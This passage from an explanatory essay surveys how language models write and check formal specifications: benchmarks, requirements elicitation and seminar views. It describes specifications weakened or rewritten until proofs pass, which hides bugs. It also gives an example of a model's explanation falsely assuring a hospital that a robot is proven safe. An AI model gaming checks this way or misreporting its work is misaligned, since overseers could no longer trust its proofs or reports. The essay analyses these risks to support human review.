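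To check the translation rules, the researchers generated over 7,000 small random models. For each one, a separate program determined whether the model should satisfy a requirement, and they compared this with a model checker's result for the generated formula. The comparison showed that, for requirements that apply only while a system is in a certain mode, an early version of the formula imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. The stranded robot's drawer could open for the same reason. Mavridou and colleagues, who have long experience of formal logic, write that a manual inspection could easily have missed the error.

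Their method compares formulas with structured English, so it can't detect a mistake made in writing the structured English. One of RTX's requirements is that a detector notice a runway incursion with probability "greater than 0.99%" before the aircraft gets too close. Taken literally, RTX's wording would let the detector miss 99 incursions in 100. The formal version uses 0.9999, which is probably what RTX meant, because a similar requirement uses 99.99%. If RTX meant 99%, the formula allows only a hundredth as many misses as RTX intended.

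Another RTX requirement is that the sensor system be "accurate" under ideal conditions. Its formal version requires the estimate to equal the true value. That may be sensible in a model with only a few possible values, but no real sensor can measure distance exactly. The researchers spent about 30 hours discussing the 21 requirements with RTX, or nearly an hour and a half on each, compared with a few minutes for the dressing robot.

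Structured English may also help language models. Mavridou and colleagues report that in one of their projects, translating requirements into FRET's language first gave much more accurate results than going straight to temporal logic, though they give no figures. They also cite a study that found gains of 18–43% from an intermediate step, but it was about translating program code.

### Benchmarks for generated specifications

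Language models have become much better at proving that code meets a given specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code with proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming. On a narrower test of verification in Dafny, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

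Models do less well when they have to write the specification themselves. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) gave them 581 programming-contest problems. A specification counted as correct if, on a hidden set of tests, it accepted every valid input and right answer and rejected every invalid input and wrong answer. In a simplified example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One faulty specification requires only that the number be at the position returned, so for 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, it would accept the fourth position, although the right answer is the second.

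The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models solved between 51% and 58%. The models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve in code. A language model used as a judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught, which is a reason to be cautious about the judge in the human–robot study. Adding more tests lowered the scores, so some of the specifications that passed may be wrong.

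Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined 7,081 generated specifications that came with code and a successful proof. Only 42.3% passed three further checks: that the specification wasn't trivial, that it gave the right verdict on test cases, and that it was equivalent to a reference. In one failure, a function had to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

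Many of the specifications that failed these checks may be fine. For 55% of those that failed, the only evidence against them was a failed attempt to prove that they matched the reference. Of 61 suspicious references that were reviewed, 36 were judged probably defective. After one was repaired, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed against it matched it. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are well behind the current best, so newer ones might do better.

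*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that most work in program verification judges a specification by whether a given program satisfies it. The other evaluations described here use reference answers or tests. All of these methods assume the stated task is correct, which is reasonable for a programming contest because the organisers decide which answers are correct. But if a hospital's requirement omits patients on the floor, a model that scores 100% on any of these benchmarks could still translate it into a specification with the same omission.

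### Finding what nobody asked for

There is much less evidence on whether language models can find missing requirements. *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025) compared a model with a human expert at eliciting requirements for a software system, with limits on time and prompts. Evaluators rated the model's requirements 1.12 points higher for alignment, with a trend towards greater completeness (10.2%). The model worked 720 times as fast, at 0.06% of the cost. These results are encouraging, but the completeness ratings are opinions and don't measure how many real dangers the requirements left out.

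*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) deals more directly with hazards. It uses a model to propose unsafe commands and ways they could arise, and measures how many of the proposals an engineer accepts as valid. The acceptance rate would show whether the proposals waste the engineer's time, but checking whether they cover the important hazards would require comparing them with a list of known ones.

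*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of written requirements and found them better at avoiding false alarms than at detecting real problems. The paper attributes some of their failures to a lack of engineering judgement about the domain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports evidence that language models can make requirements inspection worse.

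A better test would ask a model and a team of human analysts to list properties to verify for the same new robot, then compare both lists with the problems the robot later caused. Those problems would have to occur after the model's training data was collected, or the model could list them from memory.

### What is left for people

The organisers of the Dagstuhl seminar expect automatic code generation from high-level specifications to become a dominant way to develop software. If it does, writing and maintaining good specifications will become an essential skill for engineers. On this view, people will still have to decide what the software should do, even when code and proofs are easier to produce.

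One talk at the seminar suggested that models can't yet take over that job as well. Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed had people and AI agents work on the same task, designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they settled on details too early, lost track of context and let errors of meaning spread from one document to the next. He called the results "specifictions". The findings are preliminary and come from one design task. Still, a document that looks like a specification is dangerous if the people who approve it judge it by its form.

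Language models can still help with the content of a property. A group at the seminar that included Pamela Zave thought experts could usefully ask a model to question their assumptions and suggest edge cases when describing a system's environment, but that non-experts shouldn't rely on one because they couldn't evaluate its output. For example, a nurse could ask for ten ways the corridor robot might fail to notice someone, and the list would be worth having even if the only useful answer was a patient on the floor. The suggestions don't have to be reliable, as long as someone competent reviews them and nobody treats the list as complete.

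The participants disagreed about using models to judge specifications. One group listed this among promising approaches for tasks that have no conventional way to check an answer. Another group wanted models to generate and explain specifications but not to judge them, and warned of bias when the same model writes both the code and the specification.

### When one model writes everything

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied how wrong code can affect a specification. They used 1,403 human-written contest programs, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave models including GPT-5.5 each program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a formal specification. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification.

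Some specifications written by language models pass even though the code is wrong. Suppose a hospital requires its robot to command a stop within one second of detecting a person, but the code takes ten. A model that reads both the requirement and the code might specify that the command comes "eventually", which is too weak to expose the error, or "within ten seconds", which copies it, and the code would satisfy either property. Wang, Chen and colleagues call the first kind of specification "weak" and the second "misled", and found that more elaborate prompting did not fully prevent them. In their comparison, a method that reasoned about the code in ordinary language was better at predicting whether a program met its requirement.

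Automatic repair can make this worse. The tool in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* (2025) has a model rewrite part of a specification when an incorrect clause makes verification fail. But a failed proof doesn't show whether the clause or the code is at fault. If the code is wrong, rewriting the clause until the proof succeeds removes the evidence of the bug.

The risk is greatest when the same model also writes the explanation that people read. Suppose it interprets "people in the corridor" as people who are standing up. It writes a detector for standing people and a property that refers to the detector's output, then reports to the hospital that the robot has been proved to stop for people. The proof is valid, but the code, the property and the explanation all contain the same mistake, and a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation.

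A second check adds little if it overlooks the same errors as the first. Using a different model to write the property may help, but models trained on similar text may share the same assumptions. Developers can also have the property written from the requirement before any code exists, so that the code cannot influence it. That would not correct a misreading of "people", so before seeing the model's explanation, someone who knows the ward should also write down whom the robot must stop for.
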